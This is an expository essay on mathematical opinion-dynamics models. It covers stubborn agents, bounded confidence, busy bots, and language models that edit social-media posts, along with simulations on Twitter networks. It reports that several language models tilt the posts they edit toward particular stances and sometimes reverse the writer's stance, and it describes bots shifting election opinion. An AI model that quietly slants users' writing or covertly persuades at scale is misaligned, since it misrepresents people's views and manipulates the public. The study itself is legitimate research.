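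The average is easy to work out if everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. Suppose there are n ordinary agents, k of them currently in favour, plus α stubborn supporters and β stubborn opponents. The count k goes up when a step picks one of the n − k ordinary opponents and that person copies one of the k + α supporters. It goes down when a step picks one of the k ordinary supporters and that person copies one of the n − k + β opponents. The chances are proportional to:

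up: (n − k)(k + α)

down: k(n − k + β)

The difference is nα − k(α + β), which is zero when k/n = α/(α + β). The long-run average share in favour therefore equals the share among the stubborn agents, whatever views the ordinary agents start with.

The spread around that average is more surprising, because with one stubborn agent on each side, a 50–50 split is no more common than a 99–1 split. Over a long period, the population must go from k supporters to k + 1 as often as it goes back. The chance of going up from k is proportional to (n − k)(k + 1), and the chance of coming down from k + 1 is proportional to (k + 1)(n − k). These are equal, so the population spends as much time at k + 1 as at k. This holds for every k, so all splits are equally common.

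Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, found this uniform distribution, and showed that the spread narrows as the number of stubborn agents grows. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet’s Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, give the exact distribution for any α and β. In a large population, the share x in favour follows a Beta distribution, in which the relative frequency of each x is

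x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1)

Its variance is αβ / [(α + β)²(α + β + 1)]. With equal numbers of stubborn agents on both sides, the mean is always a half, but adding more to both sides reduces the variance.

| Stubborn agents for and against | Average share in favour | Standard deviation (percentage points) | How often a majority is in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 29 | 50% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24 | 75% |
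| 20 and 20 | 50% | 8 | 50% |
| 21 and 20 | 51% | 8 | 56% |
| 30 and 20 | 60% | 7 | 92% |

With one stubborn agent on each side, one side or the other has more than 60% support 80% of the time. With twenty on each side, that happens about 20% of the time. Two equally strong chatbots on opposite sides could likewise make such large majorities rare while the population shift stayed at zero.

The table also shows that the effect of adding a stubborn supporter depends on the existing opposition. Adding one raises average support by 17 points in a population with one stubborn agent on each side, but by only about 1 point in a population with twenty on each side. The added supporter is perfectly persuasive in both cases, since every ordinary agent who picks it adopts its opinion, so a test of single encounters would find no difference between them.

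An AI that talks to many people at once should count for more than one agent. *Voting Contagion* (2016), which applies the model to elections, allows the numbers of stubborn voters to be any positive real numbers, so they can represent the strength of an outside influence. The AI in the last row of the table might be one chatbot that people encounter ten times as often as any particular person. It raises average support by 10 points and the chance of a majority from 50% to 92%. When strengths are below 1, the population is lopsided more often. With strengths of 0.5 on each side, it spends about 41% of its time with more than 90% of its members on one side, compared with 20% when the strengths are 1. *Dynamical Response of Networks under External Perturbations* (Chinellato, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes a regime in which outside influence drives the population from one in which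 its members' tendency to align does.

### How long the long run is

Mobilia and colleagues showed that the spread depends on the number of stubborn agents rather than their share of the population. Taken literally, this result means that one activist on each side could keep opinion swinging between extremes in a country of fifty million, just as in a town of a thousand.

The result is much less alarming given how long it takes. In the same model, the average approaches its long-run value at a rate equal to the stubborn agents' share of the population. With one stubborn agent on each side, and everyone updating once per round on average, the gap between the average and its long-run value shrinks to 37% of its initial size after about 500 rounds in the town and about 25 million in the country. At one round a day, 25 million rounds would take about 68,000 years.

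To matter in a country within a few years, an AI would have to make up a noticeable share of people's encounters, perhaps one in twenty, which corresponds to a strength in the millions. If the opposition is similarly strong, the Beta distribution is concentrated almost entirely near its average, α/(α + β), so the split will nearly always be close to that value. Wide swings are more relevant to a committee or a small online forum, where one tireless participant already makes up a sizeable share of the conversation.

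The spread can also depend on who meets whom. The Beta result assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. When Mobilia and colleagues put two opposed stubborn agents on a ring, where people copy only their immediate neighbours, even splits became more common than lopsided ones. Their simulations on a square grid came close to the fully mixed result. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, studied an averaging model with opinions on a continuous scale and found that stubborn agents and random meetings together produced lasting disagreement and persistent fluctuations. In such a population, one late survey can be a poor guide to the long-run distribution.

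The copying rule raises a more serious doubt. In the standard voter model, a group's pull is proportional to its size. *Breaking co-existence* (Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a rule in which pull is the group's share of the population raised to a power q. If q is 0.5, a group with 1% of the population has a pull of 10%, so small minorities become hard to eliminate. Suppose stubborn supporters make up 5% of a very large population and nobody is stubborn on the other side. With q at 1, as in the standard model, every ordinary agent ends up in favour. With q at 0.5, solving the paper's equation gives about 52%, compared with 50% if there were no stubborn agents. Kitching and colleagues note that experiments with people have found this sort of disproportionate minority influence, which is a good reason to distrust predictions of unanimity, even from models that predict the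 direction of influence correctly.

### When a persuader cannot backfire

The size and speed of the pull vary enormously between these models. But a short proof shows that in the averaging models and the standard voter model, an AI at either end of the opinion scale never pushes anyone's long-run opinion away from its own.

Suppose two copies of a population start with the same opinions. In the second copy, some people give attention to an AI whose opinion is fixed at 1, the top of the scale. They take that attention from other people or from their own past opinions, and give no one else more than before. Each person in the second copy has a double in the first. Suppose also that, in some round, everyone in the second copy is at least as favourable as their double, as is true at the start.

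Anna's next opinion is a weighted average, and it is convenient to treat her own starting opinion as one of the opinions she hears. Let uⱼ be her double's weight on opinion j and xⱼ the opinion itself. In the AI copy these become u′ⱼ and x′ⱼ, and the AI gets the weight a that the others have lost. Then:

Σu′ⱼx′ⱼ + a ≥ Σu′ⱼxⱼ + a ≥ Σuⱼxⱼ

The left side is Anna's next opinion with the AI, and the right side is her double's. The first inequality holds because each x′ⱼ is at least xⱼ and no weight is negative. The second holds because the weight a moves to an opinion of 1 from people whose opinions were at most 1. So in the next round, Anna and everybody else are still at least as favourable as their doubles. The same argument applies to every later round, and hence to the long run.

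The proof does not depend on the shape of the network or on how many other stubborn agents argue the opposite case. The weights can change over time, provided they change in the same way in both copies. In *Opinion Dynamics with Stubborn Agents*, for instance, people become steadily more stubborn and less affected by new posts. The proof also covers the standard voter model if each x is a person's probability of being in favour, because copying a random person makes that probability an average of other people's probabilities.

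It also limits rank reversal. If the first copy has a weaker AI and the second has a stronger one that takes at least as much attention from every person, the stronger AI's population shift is at least as large. This isn't guaranteed if the AI is stronger only on average in a sample of tested individuals.

The condition that the AI sits at the end of the scale matters because an AI elsewhere on the scale can move some people away from its view. Suppose a chatbot argues for a congestion charge of £7, on a scale from £0 to £10. Carla favours £9, but gives half her weight to the chatbot's figure and comes down to £8. Ben doesn't use the chatbot. He gives half his weight to his own starting figure of £3 and half to Carla's opinion, so her change takes him from £6 to £5.50, further from the chatbot's £7.

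The other two conditions concern how people listen. If Ben reacts against what Carla tells him, his weight on her opinion is negative and the first inequality can fail. Under bounded confidence, people ignore opinions too far from their own. An AI that moves Anna can then also change who listens to her, so that the weights differ between the two copies.

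## Models in which more influence on individuals moves the group less, or the other way

In an averaging model, people keep listening to the same friends no matter how much those friends' opinions change. If people stop listening to anyone whose views have become too different, an AI that changes one person's mind very quickly may lose everyone that person could have persuaded. An AI can also draw attention away from a source that would have had more effect on people. In both cases, the stronger persuader may help its side less, and occasionally it hurts its side.

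### People who stop listening

Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause built one of the best-known models of bounded confidence. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and everyone has the same confidence limit, ε. In each round, a person moves to the plain average of all opinions within ε of their own, including their own current one:

xᵢ(next) = average of all xⱼ for which |xᵢ − xⱼ| ≤ ε

Suppose Ben is at 0.5, Anna is at 0.7 and the limit is 0.21. Left to themselves, they would meet at 0.6. Now suppose a persuader who always stays at 0.9 joins them. Anna can hear both Ben and the persuader, so she takes the average of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and stays at 0.7. Ben is too far away to hear the persuader, but Anna draws him up to 0.6. Over the next two rounds Anna rises to 0.76 and Ben to 0.69. Ben is then within 0.21 of the persuader, and both he and Anna converge on 0.9.

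With five persuaders at 0.9, Anna immediately moves to the average of seven opinions, which is 0.814. Ben moves to 0.6 as before, because he responds to Anna's previous opinion. They are now 0.214 apart, slightly more than the limit, so they never influence each other again. Anna goes on to 0.9 and Ben stays at 0.6.

| Persuaders at 0.9 | Anna after one round | Average first-round shift | Long-run average | Population shift |
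|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.814 | 0.107 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.873 | 0.136 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Five persuaders have more than twice the first-round effect of one but shift the population half as much, which is a rank reversal. The population also fragments, since Anna and Ben would have agreed with each other if there had been fewer persuaders or none. Following Anna for longer would not reveal the problem, because she ends up at 0.9 in every row, so Ben's opinion has to be measured too.

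*Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014) treats a group of m radicals as equivalent to one charismatic leader who counts m times for everybody within range. So the third row could equally describe one chatbot with five times the weight of an ordinary acquaintance, rather than separate persuaders.

The same numbers produce a sign reversal if someone is already arguing for the chatbot's position. Suppose a human campaigner at 0.9 is there from the start and would bring both friends to 0.9 without any AI. Now add a chatbot that also argues for 0.9 and counts four times. After one round Anna is at 0.814 instead of 0.7, so a trial would record a substantial shift towards the chatbot's position. But the long-run average falls from 0.9 to 0.75, because Ben no longer reaches 0.9. This would still happen if 0.9 were the top of the scale. In an averaging model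 with fixed weights, a persuader at the top of the scale can't backfire.

The example depends heavily on the confidence limit. Below 0.2, nobody hears anybody, so no opinions change. At a limit of 0.22 it takes six persuaders to lose Ben, and at 0.29 it takes 59. At 0.3 or above, no number of persuaders is enough, because Ben, at 0.6, can then hear them himself.

### Hegselmann's radicals

Hegselmann simulated 50 ordinary people with between 1 and 50 radicals holding the opinion 0.9, at each of 50 confidence limits from 0.01 to 0.5, and counted how many ordinary people ended up at 0.9. At some limits, the number of converts fell mildly but steadily as he added radicals. At others, a few radicals converted nobody, a somewhat larger group converted everybody, and a still larger group converted fewer people.

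He also tried a version in which closed-mindedness spreads. People average both the opinions and the confidence limits of those they listen to, and the radicals' limit is zero, so listening to radicals makes people less willing to listen to anyone. Everyone converted only at much higher starting limits, and at some limits adding radicals could still reduce the number of converts.

For Anna and Ben, this extra rule undoes the reversal. With one persuader, Anna's limit drops to 0.14 after the first round, so the persuader no longer influences her and she settles with Ben at 0.65. With five, her limit drops to 0.06, so she stays at 0.814 and Ben stays at 0.6. The population shifts are 0.05 and 0.107, the same as after the first round, so the five persuaders move the population more. Plausible changes to the update rule can therefore remove a rank reversal as well as create one.

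Hegselmann acknowledges that his results are preliminary. He ran each combination of settings only once, always with the ordinary people's opinions spaced evenly between 0 and 1, and he warns that even spacing could hide effects of the clumps and gaps in a random population. He also had not checked whether the results depend on the ratio of radicals to ordinary people or on their absolute numbers. These caveats are serious because the model has sharp cut-offs. In the worked example, Anna and Ben stop influencing each other because the distance between their opinions exceeds the limit by 0.004.

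Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders* (2015) extends the model to any constant signal but again spaces the starting opinions evenly. Even this simple model surprised them. Hegselmann's talk about their original analysis, *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (2023), is subtitled "What We Overlooked, Underestimated, and Got Wrong".

Hegselmann counted converts and left average opinions for later work, so his results don't directly show how far the population shifted. A drop from all 50 converts to 30 would normally lower the average too, but a drop from 20 to 18 could be outweighed by other people who end up closer to 0.9 than before without reaching it. Simulations with two opposed stubborn groups, random starting opinions and 200 runs per setting suggest that the distinction matters. A large group often won fewer followers than a medium-sized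 one, but in the settings tried, a small group was never the best at bringing everyone's opinions closer to its own than to its rival's. More radicals winning fewer converts therefore looks like a sturdier result than more radicals shifting the average less, and a population measure based on averages might show fewer reversals than one that counts converts.

### Bots that send fewer messages

A similar effect appears in a model with no scale of opinions. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) tried to explain why automated accounts on social networks seemed to have few human contacts and little direct influence, while their messages spread quickly. They propose that the messages may spread because the direct influence is weak.

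Keijzer and Mäs adapted a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Each person has a belief on each of three topics, with three possible beliefs per topic. When one person sends another a message about a topic they disagree on, the chance that the receiver adopts the sender's belief equals the share of topics on which the two already agree, so people who agree on nothing cannot influence each other. The bot's messages follow the same rule, but the bot never changes its own beliefs, one of which nobody else holds at the start. They tracked how far that belief spread.

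Suppose that, of three topics, Anna agrees with the bot on one and with her friend Ben on the other two. Ben and the bot agree on nothing, so the bot can't persuade him directly. If the bot gives Anna a new belief on a topic where she agreed with Ben, she and Ben still agree on one topic, and each message from her has a one-in-three chance of changing his mind. But if the bot persuades Anna again before she talks to Ben, she will agree with the bot on everything and with Ben on nothing, and the new belief will spread no further. This is less likely if the bot sends fewer messages, because Anna and Ben have more time to talk.

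The main simulations had 144 people in a ring, each tied to the 12 nearest others. Keijzer and Mäs varied the share of people the bot could message and the share of all messages that came from the bot, each between 5% and 95%, and ran each of the 100 combinations 25 times. On average, raising the bot's share of messages by ten percentage points reduced the final spread of its belief by 2.3 points, and raising the share of people it could message by ten points reduced it by 1.9. The decline was steepest when these shares were low. According to their most detailed regression, the bot's belief spread to about 94% of the population when both shares were at their lowest and about 56% when both were at their highest.

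Nobody would have held that belief without the bot, so 56% is still a large shift of the population in the bot's favour. More effort brings a smaller gain here, but never a loss.

In one of the paper's comparisons, where the bot sent 15% of messages, increasing its contacts from 5% of people to 95% raised adoption among direct contacts from 5% to 73% and lowered adoption among everyone else from 79% to 4%. These figures seem to be shares of the whole population. If so, total adoption falls only from about 84% to 77%, and most of the change within each group comes from the group's size, because a bot in contact with 95% of people leaves only 5% for its contacts to persuade.

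With the bot's contacts fixed at 95% of the population, sending more messages cut adoption among them from 84% to 55%. Keijzer and Mäs had not expected this. They suggest that a contact who adopts the belief may later drop it, and that if it never reached her friends, none of them can remind her of it.

A message from a "weak" bot is as likely to persuade a given receiver as a message from the other kind, so a trial of single messages would find no difference. The rank reversal appears if researchers compare doses. A trial that delivered a week's worth of messages and questioned people straight afterwards would probably favour the busy bot, since in a typical run it won over its contacts quickly and then stalled. A much later survey of the same contacts might rank the two correctly. The result for contacts is about reach, which the per-conversation shift doesn't measure.

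Keijzer and Mäs found the same pattern when people sent messages to all their contacts at once, when some ties ran in only one direction, when the network was a grid instead of a ring, and when anywhere from none to all of the ties were randomly rewired. The one exception came when the bot was connected only to the twelfth of the population with the fewest ties. Sending more messages then helped it. Keijzer and Mäs suspected that such people belong to small, tightly knit groups of friends who reinforce one another's beliefs.

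The mechanism applies equally to true beliefs. A chatbot that quickly talks its users out of a conspiracy theory could leave them with little influence over friends who still believe it, whereas one that persuades its users more slowly might eventually change those friends' minds too.

Keijzer and Mäs call their effect "a largely untested hypothesis" and say that direct tests are missing. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) keeps that caution by attributing the effect to agent-based models, but *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes it in its background as something that covert bots on social media do. The simulations show that the argument is coherent and holds up under several changes of assumption, but not how often real friendships work this way.

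### Influence that replaces other influence

An AI can also move a population's average opinion away from the AI's position, even when no one refuses to listen. Time spent with a chatbot may replace time with someone who would have moved the user further toward that position.

Suppose the members of a residents' association start at 0.3 on a proposal. They keep a weight of 0.2 on that opinion and otherwise follow a campaigner who always stays at 0.9. They settle at

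0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78

Now a chatbot that argues for 0.5 takes a fifth of the attention they gave the campaigner. The chatbot's weight is 0.16, the campaigner's falls to 0.64, and the members settle at

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.716

The population shift is −0.064. A trial with members who haven't yet heard the campaigner would give the opposite sign. If a member at 0.3 gives the chatbot the same weight of 0.16 and otherwise keeps her opinion, she moves to 0.332, a shift of +0.032. A more persuasive chatbot would widen the gap between the two results. If it took two fifths of the campaigner's share, it would move the participant up by 0.064 and the association's long-run average down by 0.128.

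If a is the weight that people give the AI, both results come from very similar formulas:

shift in the trial = a × (AI's position − participant's present opinion)

population shift = a × (AI's position − position of the source it displaces)

The AI's effect on individuals and its effect on the group have opposite signs whenever its position lies between the individuals' own position and that of the source it displaces. A moderate chatbot can therefore make lukewarm people more supportive of a proposal and still reduce overall support for it, if those people would otherwise have become enthusiasts. An AI at the top of the scale can't do this, because no source it displaces is higher.

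A good objection to the example is that the reversal depends on testing people whose opinions are about to change for other reasons. If researchers ran the trial after opinions had settled, participants would start at 0.78, and a conversation with the chatbot would move them down to about 0.735. The trial would then get the sign of the effect right, though still not its size. Opinions could be about to change when a policy has just been announced or early in a campaign, but this seems much less likely with a question people have argued about for years.

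This reversal also doesn't require people to influence one another. Each member's settled opinion depends only on the campaigner, the chatbot and where that member started. A randomised trial of individuals would therefore detect the reversal, provided the trial lasted until opinions settled and the control group could keep listening to the campaigner. Displaced influence is a strong reason to run longer and more realistic trials, but by itself a weak reason to measure whole populations. The case for measuring whole populations is stronger if the campaigner reaches most people through friends, because members who use the chatbot then also pass on less of the campaigner's view to members who don't.

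The assumption that attention is fixed also matters, because if people talk to the chatbot instead of watching television, the chatbot takes no attention from the campaigner. The average opinion then rises or falls depending on whether the chatbot's position is above or below people's current opinions. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* studies a related question in a different model, a network of two people and one bot, and derives the minimum strength the bot needs to raise the people's long-run opinions.

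### Majorities that survive persuasion

Sometimes a side loses even though its stubborn agents helped it. The loss can look like backfire, especially when the rules of conversation also favour that side.

Colaiori and Castellano (2016), in *Consensus versus persistence of disagreement in opinion formation*, studied a population in which people support a proposal, oppose it or are undecided, and some supporters are stubborn. When two people meet, one may convince the other, or they may argue and one or both may end up undecided. Colaiori and Castellano varied the probabilities of these outcomes and found combinations in which every rule favours the supporters, yet most people go on opposing the proposal.

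Illustrative numbers show how. When an ordinary supporter meets an opponent, the opponent becomes undecided 60% of the time and the supporter does so the other 40%. A stubborn supporter also makes an opponent undecided 60% of the time, and otherwise nothing happens. Supporters convince undecided people in 50% of meetings and opponents in 40%. If all the ordinary people start out opposed, the equations give these long-run results:

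| Stubborn supporters, as a share of the population | Ordinary people opposed | Ordinary people in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% |
| 8% | 78% | 4% |
| 9% | 0% | 100% |

The opposition survives because of its size. In any one meeting, a supporter is more likely than an opponent to convince an undecided person, but with opponents at 90%, undecided people meet opponents far more often. Colaiori and Castellano note that without the undecided state, rules that favoured the supporters would always lead to unanimous support.

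In the table, more stubborn supporters always mean fewer opponents, and Colaiori and Castellano show that this holds generally. They find the possible long-run states from the points where two curves cross, one where support stops changing and one where opposition does. Adding stubborn supporters shifts the curves, and the stable crossing point always moves towards less opposition. Eventually that state either merges with unanimous support or disappears, as it does in the example at about 8.3%.

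The stubborn supporters fail to win, but they don't cause the majority against them. A persuader can have a positive population shift even when the population still rejects its view. A single measurement can also badly underestimate a persuader near the tipping point, because increasing the share of stubborn supporters from 8% to 9% changes the outcome from a large majority against to unanimity in favour.

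Everyone in a finite population eventually agrees with the stubborn agents, as in the voter model with stubborn agents on only one side. But when the population is large, the opposing majorities in the table may last a very long time.

*Collective beliefs and individual stubbornness in the dynamics of public debates* (Galam, 2010) gives a second example, with no undecided people. People meet in pairs, and when two people disagree, a bias shared by the whole population decides which of them gives way. Stubborn people never give way. Suppose the bias favours supporters of a proposal only 30% of the time. With no stubborn people on either side, support dies out. If 20% of the population are stubborn supporters, support settles at 35%. The proposal loses, but the stubborn supporters have raised the vote by 35 points, counting themselves. They would need to make up about 29% of the population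 for support to reach 50%.

A falling trend can be equally misleading. In another of Galam's cases, there is no shared bias, 10% of people are stubborn supporters and 20% are stubborn opponents. Support starts at 70%, drops below half within five rounds and ends at a third. Raising the share of stubborn supporters to 15% would lift the final level to about 43%, but someone who saw only the decline might blame them for putting people off.

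### What each kind of reversal requires

These results depend on quite different assumptions, so evidence for one of them says little about the others.

| Mechanism | Possible result | Conditions | Would following the AI's users for longer reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence | Rank reversal and fragmentation; sign reversal if others already argue the AI's case | People ignore distant opinions; users link the AI to people it can't reach; the AI moves users faster than their friends can follow | Not in the worked example, where the user ends up in the same place |
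| Busy bots | Rank reversal between larger and smaller doses | People who agree on nothing have no influence on each other; the bot's messages keep arriving between conversations with friends | Partly, since a busy bot may also lose its own contacts |
| Displaced influence | Sign reversal | The AI's position lies between users' present opinions and those of the source it displaces | Yes, if the trial lasts until opinions settle |
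| Undecided people or a shared bias | Failure to win, with no reversal | Enough initial opposition or bias, and too few stubborn supporters to overcome it | There is no reversal to find |

The bounded-confidence result also depends on whether influence stops completely or only weakens. Suppose Ben, stuck at 0.6, still gave Anna 1% of his attention after she had moved to 0.9. The distance between them would halve about every 69 rounds, and he would eventually reach 0.9 regardless of the number of persuaders. The rank reversal would then be temporary, but at one round a week, Ben would still be only halfway there after 16 months, which is longer than most election campaigns.

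## Simulations on real social networks

On a platform like Twitter (now X), a few accounts have huge audiences and most have hardly any. Models with two friends or a ring of neighbours leave this out, so several researchers have run models with stubborn agents on real networks, recorded as lists of which accounts follow which. These lists show who can see whose posts, but the researchers still have to estimate or assume what people think, how firmly they hold their opinions and how they respond to what they read.

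### How language models tilt the posts they edit

Tsirtsis and colleagues first gave nine language models short human-written arguments and tweets on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to write a post based on each argument or improve each tweet, keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Text classifiers scored every original and edited version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The tilt is the edited version's score minus the original's.

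Most of the models tilted posts on most of the topics, largely in the same direction as the other models. Gemma 3 12B, the small Google model used in the later simulations, tilted tweets in favour of five topics, including feminism and Donald Trump, and against only one, atheism. A model's stated opinions predicted its edits poorly, with a correlation of 0.41. The models tended to express favourable opinions of atheism but edit posts against it.

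These results leave out edits that reversed the writer's stance, because people would be unlikely to post them. Such reversals were common on some topics. When Gemma edited tweets against feminism, 61% of its versions were in favour, while fewer than 1% of its edits went from for to against. The figures for GPT-5.6 Luna were 19% and 1%. If some users post edits without reading them, the real tilt is larger than the estimate.

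The scores are harder to interpret as opinions. In one example, a user asks Hillary Clinton to stop emailing, but adds that they are still voting for her. The edited version makes the same two points more warmly, and the score rises from 0.72 to 0.98. This is probably because the edit makes the writer's side easier to classify, and a reader might not see a stronger opinion at all. This effect should mostly cancel out in the average tilt, which comes from equal numbers of posts for and against, but it makes it hard to tell how far a tilt of 0.1 would shift anyone's opinion.

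Tsirtsis and colleagues also measured the slant in Grok's explanations of posts about abortion. Grok produced 1,170 short claims about 78 posts, half pro-life and half pro-choice. The claims supported the writer's side an estimated 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life. Grok's guideline to challenge mainstream narratives accounted for about 20 of those points. However, the simulations use Gemma's edits, not Grok's explanations.

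### From a tilted post to a shifted population

The model is a version of Friedkin and Johnsen's, in which people never entirely give up their starting opinion. When someone with opinion x writes a post, readers see

mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the AI's fixed position and m is the weight that the writer's own opinion keeps after editing.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.4 and gives that opinion a weight of 0.1, the AI's position is 0.8 and m is 0.9. The first posts read as 0.44, a one-off tilt of 0.04. Readers move to 0.436 and write their next posts from there, and the AI lifts those posts too. Opinions stop moving when

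x = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 0.8)

which gives x ≈ 0.589. The average has risen by 0.189, about 4.7 times the one-off tilt. With λ for the weight on the starting opinion, the general formula is

long-run shift ÷ one-off tilt = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that this holds even if people start with different opinions, provided everyone is equally stubborn and influences others as much as others influence them. The long-run shift exceeds the one-off tilt whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. If λ were 0.5 in the example, the population would move 0.91 times as far as the first posts did.

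The ratio of the long-run shift to the one-off tilt is highest for very slight edits, where it approaches (1 − λ)/λ. Heavier edits still move the population further. With m at 0.5, the one-off tilt in the example is 0.2 and the long-run shift is 0.327, only 1.6 times as large. So a platform that tests edits one at a time would underestimate the long-run effect of the slightest edits by the largest factor.

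This ratio compares people's opinions with a piece of text, so it differs a little from the amplification ratio, which divides by the first shift in people's opinions. In the example, readers' opinions first shift by 0.036, so the amplification ratio is 5.3.

### Eighty thousand Twitter users

Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran the model on a Twitter network of 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line formula for editing with a curve fitted to Gemma's actual edits on each topic. They picked 60% of users at random to have every post edited, left the other users' posts unedited and ran the model for 100 rounds.

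On abortion, the AI's effect on the long-run average was up to 8.9 times the one-off tilt. The effect was largest when the two sides started out almost equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller side. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

The 8.9 figure is the highest from a grid of settings, and it probably depends on people being very easy to influence. In the linear formula, a ratio that high requires a λ of about 0.1 or less. With λ at 0.3, which Tsirtsis and colleagues used for several other results, the ratio can't go above 2.3. The simulation isn't linear, so these limits are only a rough guide.

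The Twitter data contain no information about users' stubbornness, λ, so Tsirtsis and colleagues drew each user's value from a bell curve around an average they chose. They also drew the starting opinions at random, with supporters clustered around 0.75 and opponents around 0.25. They scattered both groups across the network without regard to who follows whom, although real users tend to follow people who agree with them.

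The shift was always in the direction of the AI's tilt, but we learn little about Twitter from this. If editing never lowers a post's score, backfiring is impossible on any network, by the same argument as in the averaging models.

In a variant of the model, people become less likely to use the AI as their opinions move away from the middle of the scale. The steeper this drop in use, the further the average opinion moved in the AI's direction, even though the AI was editing fewer posts. One possible explanation is sharpening, where Gemma makes firm opponents sound even more opposed. Its side would then gain when those opponents write their own posts.

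### Removing bots from a model of Twitter

Tsirtsis and colleagues added an AI to a network that didn't have one. Bots are stubborn accounts that are already in the network, so a simulation can remove them instead. *The Impact of Bots on Opinions in Social Networks* (El Hjouji, Hunter and colleagues, 2018) estimates what the opinions of 77,563 Twitter users who had discussed the second US presidential debate of 2016 would have been without bots.

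A neural network scored the users' tweets from 0 (strong support for Clinton) to 1 (strong support for Trump). Users whose tweets averaged below 0.1 or above 0.9 counted as stubborn, as did every account a detection algorithm flagged as a bot. The model gives everyone else the average opinion of the accounts they follow, weighted by how often each account tweets. Solving the model with and without the bots gives an estimate of their effect.

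| Bots in the network | Median opinion of ordinary users |
|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
| 260 pro-Trump bots | 0.76 |
| 136 pro-Clinton bots | 0.26 |
| Both groups | 0.42 |

The Clinton bots had the larger estimated effect even though there were far fewer of them. They had about as many followers each as the Trump bots but tweeted more about the election, with a median of 475 tweets compared with 318. The median for ordinary users was five or six. Part of the difference also comes from the starting opinion of 0.58, which had more room to fall than to rise. The Clinton bots moved opinion 55% of the way to 0, while the Trump bots moved it 43% of the way to 1.

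El Hjouji and colleagues repeated the calculation with every account given the same weight, however much it tweeted. The bots then moved the mean from 0.23 to 0.25, slightly towards Trump, whereas with the real tweeting rates they had moved it from 0.58 to 0.43, towards Clinton. The direction of the effect therefore depends on assuming that an account with 475 tweets has about 80 times the influence of one with six. Changing that assumption also moves the estimated mean for a network without bots by 0.35, more than twice as far as the bots moved it in either calculation.

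Keijzer and Mäs's results for busy bots give a reason to doubt strict proportionality.

The results also changed with the definition of a stubborn user:

| Tweet scores that count as stubborn | Stubborn users | Mean without bots | Mean with bots | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.075 or above 0.925 | 5,284 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Below 0.10 or above 0.90 | 7,322 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Below 0.125 or above 0.875 | 9,493 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
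| Below 0.15 or above 0.85 | 12,145 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

El Hjouji and colleagues regard the last definition as too loose because it makes 16% of the network stubborn. But nearly all of the variation is in the column without bots, which can't be checked against real tweets because that network never existed.

The estimates with bots can be checked against users' tweets. The model predicted a mean opinion of 0.42 for ordinary users, close to the 0.40 in their tweets. But its predictions for individual users had a correlation of only 0.43 with their tweets and varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.19.

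A later version of the study, *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, adds Twitter networks from the Brexit debate and the French Gilets Jaunes (Yellow Vests) protests. The correlations there were higher, at 0.78, but the predicted means were too low by 0.09 and 0.11. These errors are not much smaller than the 0.15 shift attributed to the bots in the American network.

In the Gilets Jaunes network, bots made up 12% of users and produced a large shift towards the protesters. In the Brexit network, they made up nearly 6% of users, more than ten times their share in the American network, but had almost no effect. One likely reason is that the Brexit bots had no more followers than ordinary users, although they tweeted far more. Another is that their opinions were divided much like those of ordinary users. About a third of the bots favoured Brexit, and the mean opinion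 in ordinary users' tweets was 0.34. In an averaging model, such a group hardly changes the average opinion however much it tweets, though it may still change the spread of opinions.

In this kind of model, a stubborn agent at the top of the opinion scale never lowers the population's total opinion by gaining a follower, but the returns diminish. Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, prove that a new follower adds no more to the total than the same person would have added if gained earlier.

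The researchers also consider the number of people whose opinion is above a threshold, which might correspond to voting or joining a protest. The proof of diminishing returns doesn't cover this measure. MIT Sloan's *How do online bots shift opinions?* reports their finding that a few bots could push a disproportionate number of people over the threshold in a polarised network. Two persuaders with the same population shift could therefore win different numbers of votes.

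### Persuaders that start in the middle

When people ignore opinions too far from their own, more effort to persuade them can achieve less. Tarantino, Mazza and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Static and Dynamic Strategies for Influencing Opinions in Social Networks*, using computer-generated networks rather than recorded ones. To resemble real networks, these had a few highly connected members and many small communities, with 1,000 or 2,000 people in total. Starting opinions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each person ignored opinions that differed from their own by more than a confidence limit, set between 0.05 and 0.25. The researchers turned between 0.1% and 2% of the population into stubborn agents.

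Some of these agents stayed at 1 throughout. They won over about 30% of the population almost immediately and then made slower progress, because they couldn't influence people at the other end of the scale. Adding more of them always raised the average, but the gains levelled off once they made up around 1% of the population.

Other agents started at 0.5 and moved up to 1 in steps of 0.1. In a population of 1,000, a single well-placed agent brought at least 85% of people close to 1. The share fell with more well-placed agents, because they pulled people in the middle to 0.5 so quickly that people near 0 lost contact with the middle group and stayed behind. Agents placed at random worked more slowly and did better as their numbers grew. At 2% of the population, they produced a higher average than the well-placed agents.

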